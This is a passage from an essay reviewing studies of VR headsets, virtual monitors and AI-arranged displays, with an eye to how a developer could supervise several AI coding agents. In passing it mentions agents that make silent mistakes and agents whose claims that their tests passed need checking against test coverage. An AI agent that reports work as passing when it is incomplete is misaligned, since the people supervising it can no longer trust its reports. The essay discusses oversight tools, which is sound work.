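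The faster times seem to be repeatable. Romano, Capece and colleagues had already compared a software city on a screen with one in virtual reality, and *To VR or not to VR* (2021) reports that people were faster in virtual reality in that study too. Michele Lanza was on both teams, so the results are not fully independent.

The bigger limitation for a supervisor is that both groups in the 2022 experiments looked at a 3D city. The experiments show that a headset is better than a monitor with keyboard controls for viewing a city, but they don't show whether a city is a good way to display software. A table sorted by number of functions would have shown the top three files immediately, and one participant suggested that the software highlight them. A city may be more useful for questions that no single column of a table can answer. Everyone gave a reasonable answer when asked to find the core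 of the program, and in the second experiment people took an average of 1 minute 58 seconds with the headset and 2 minutes 46 seconds with the screen, but nobody tried the task with a list of files.

A list can usually answer a developer's question, such as which agent has waited longest or which has changed the most files. A sorted list would show the answer in its first row, while a display that shows agents as buildings would require him to compare the heights of four buildings.

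### The same charts on a screen and in a room

Immersive analytics is the use of immersive displays to explore data. *To VR or not to VR* set out the plan for a more useful comparison, in which the screen showed ordinary flat charts instead of a 3D city. Thirty-two people later took part. They used two commercial dashboards on a single 13- to 15-inch screen, and a Quest 2 headset that showed matching charts in 3D on shelves around them, as if in a museum. One group of charts covered issues (bug reports and feature requests), and the other covered pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Everyone answered five questions with each display, about a different software project each time, and the order of the displays varied.

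Accuracy was high and similar with both displays. Times were also similar, except on the last question, which people answered faster in the headset. They had to find the three contributors whose issues had taken longest to resolve and then look up how many pull requests each had submitted. On the screen they had to switch between two dashboards, whereas in the headset one chart was directly above the other.

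The experiment didn't include a standard measure of load. People rated the tasks as about equally difficult with both displays, but when asked to compare the two, 24 of the 32 said the screen was easier. Half of those 24 said this was because they were used to screens. Several people complained of discomfort in the headset, including eye strain, and some found the text hard to read. Six people found the headset easier, mainly because the charts were better arranged and all in one place.

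As in Madrid, the headset's advantage appeared where it combined information that was separate on the screen. A page showing both charts, or a second monitor, might have removed that advantage, and the experimenters acknowledged that limiting people to one monitor could have influenced the results. A developer could get a similar benefit on a monitor by putting an agent's claim that its tests passed beside the list of what the tests covered.

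### Monitors that exist only in a headset

Virtual monitors show ordinary flat windows and give people more places to put them, so designers don't have to invent a spatial layout for the work itself. *Do we still need physical monitors?* (Pavanatto, North and colleagues, 2021) compared physical monitors, virtual monitors in augmented reality, and a combination of the two. People could do serious work on the virtual monitors, but performance and usability were worse than with physical ones, which the researchers attributed to the limits of the technology. The combination was a better compromise because people kept a monitor they trusted and gained extra space around it.

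A follow-up study tested alternatives for people without room for several monitors. It compared a physical workstation, three virtual monitors side by side, and a single physical monitor on which people switched between several desktops. All three setups had the same amount of screen space and the same arrangement of content. The workstation was best on every measure. Participants performed better with the virtual monitors than with the single monitor and found them easier to use.

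This directly supports the idea that glancing is easier than switching the whole screen. A developer who supervises agents from a laptop on a train might work faster with virtual monitors, but would probably do better without them at a desk with several physical monitors. Discomfort was among the most prominent problems in the follow-up.

A headset also has less room for text than it may seem, because the text should be larger than on a typical monitor. Qian and colleagues, whose system snaps windows into zones, followed Microsoft's guidance that the smallest text should be more than 0.5 degrees high. On a monitor 60 centimetres away, text 4 millimetres high covers about 0.38 degrees. Enlarging it to 0.5 degrees makes it 1.3 times as tall and wide, so it takes up 1.7 times the area, and six monitors' worth of logs would need the area of about ten monitors.

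With more panels, the developer also needs a quick way to select the one he is looking at. In a test described in Biener's doctoral thesis, people working across several virtual displays performed better when they could combine their gaze with a touchscreen than when they used touch alone. This doesn't show that gaze and touch are faster than a mouse and physical monitors.

Arranging the windows takes work too. Qian and colleagues tested this with two tasks in a Vision Pro. In the first, participants matched a layout they were shown, and in the second, they set up a workspace for programming or design. When they used the zones for the second task, they said their goal aloud, and an AI model chose the windows and proposed where to put them.

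| Average | By hand | With zones |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a layout, load (0 to 100) | 48 | 33 |
| Setting up a workspace, load (0 to 100) | 34 | 22 |
| Setting up a workspace, time | 218 s | 168 s |

In the first task, the zones significantly reduced effort, frustration and physical demand, but not mental demand. In the second, mental demand fell too. That result is less convincing because everyone set up the workspace by hand first, so they had already thought about which windows they needed before using the zones. They kept about 90 per cent of the windows the model suggested, but often changed their sizes. Satisfaction was about the same with both methods.

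These reductions of 12 and 14 points come from comparing two ways of arranging windows in a headset. They are about as large as the 12 points by which the Quest 2 raised load during the week of office work. The tasks were too different to subtract one figure from the other, but clumsy window controls could cancel any reduction in load from the extra space. Participants reported that when they placed windows by hand, the space became crowded and some windows covered others. The 50 seconds saved in setting up a workspace matter little if the developer does it once a day, but would matter more if each new agent opened several windows that he had to place.

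### An AI model that draws the scene

An AI model could also choose the layout of a 3D scene, so that a designer wouldn't have to decide in advance what distance and height represent. In *Large Language Models as Visualization Agents for Immersive Binary Reverse Engineering*, Brown and Mulder (2025) describe a prototype they built for people who work out what a program does from its compiled form, as security analysts do with suspected malware. In virtual reality, the analyst sees the program's call graph, a diagram of which functions use which others. A language model examines the program with analysis tools, then chooses each function's position, shape and colour.

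In a pilot test, the models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced 40 graphs of two small programs. Half of the time, the instructions included design advice, such as grouping related functions and avoiding clutter. Four graduate students rated the graphs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including clarity, correctness and how little mental effort they took to interpret. The average rating was 2.75 for a standard utility and 3.11 for a program the researchers wrote for the test. Design advice made little difference. Graphs averaged 3.00 with it and 2.86 without it.

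The students looked at the graphs on a desktop screen and didn't have to answer questions about the programs, so their ratings are not evidence that a headset reduces load. Using the prototype also differs from supervising agents. One AI model draws a picture of a program for an analyst, who doesn't have to notice which of several agents needs help.

The pilot reveals practical problems with building such a display. For each program, the highest-rated and lowest-rated graphs came from the same model with the same instructions. A developer who regenerated a graph might get a different and much worse one, and any locations learned from the first would be useless. Each graph also took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to produce, and programs with more than a few dozen functions exceeded the models' limits. Newer models may be faster and handle larger programs, but the display would still have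 to keep existing items in place when it added new ones.

Experimenters could test whether a headset helps someone supervise agents by showing ParallelPilot's dashboard and the agents' windows on two monitors and, for comparison, in a headset. Some agents should make silent mistakes like agent 1's. The experimenters would need to record how soon the developer turned to an agent that asked for help, how many silent mistakes he found, and how he rated his cognitive load. He might turn to the right agent sooner if each had a fixed position in the headset, but the fixed position alone would not show him that agent 1 had assumed calm weather.
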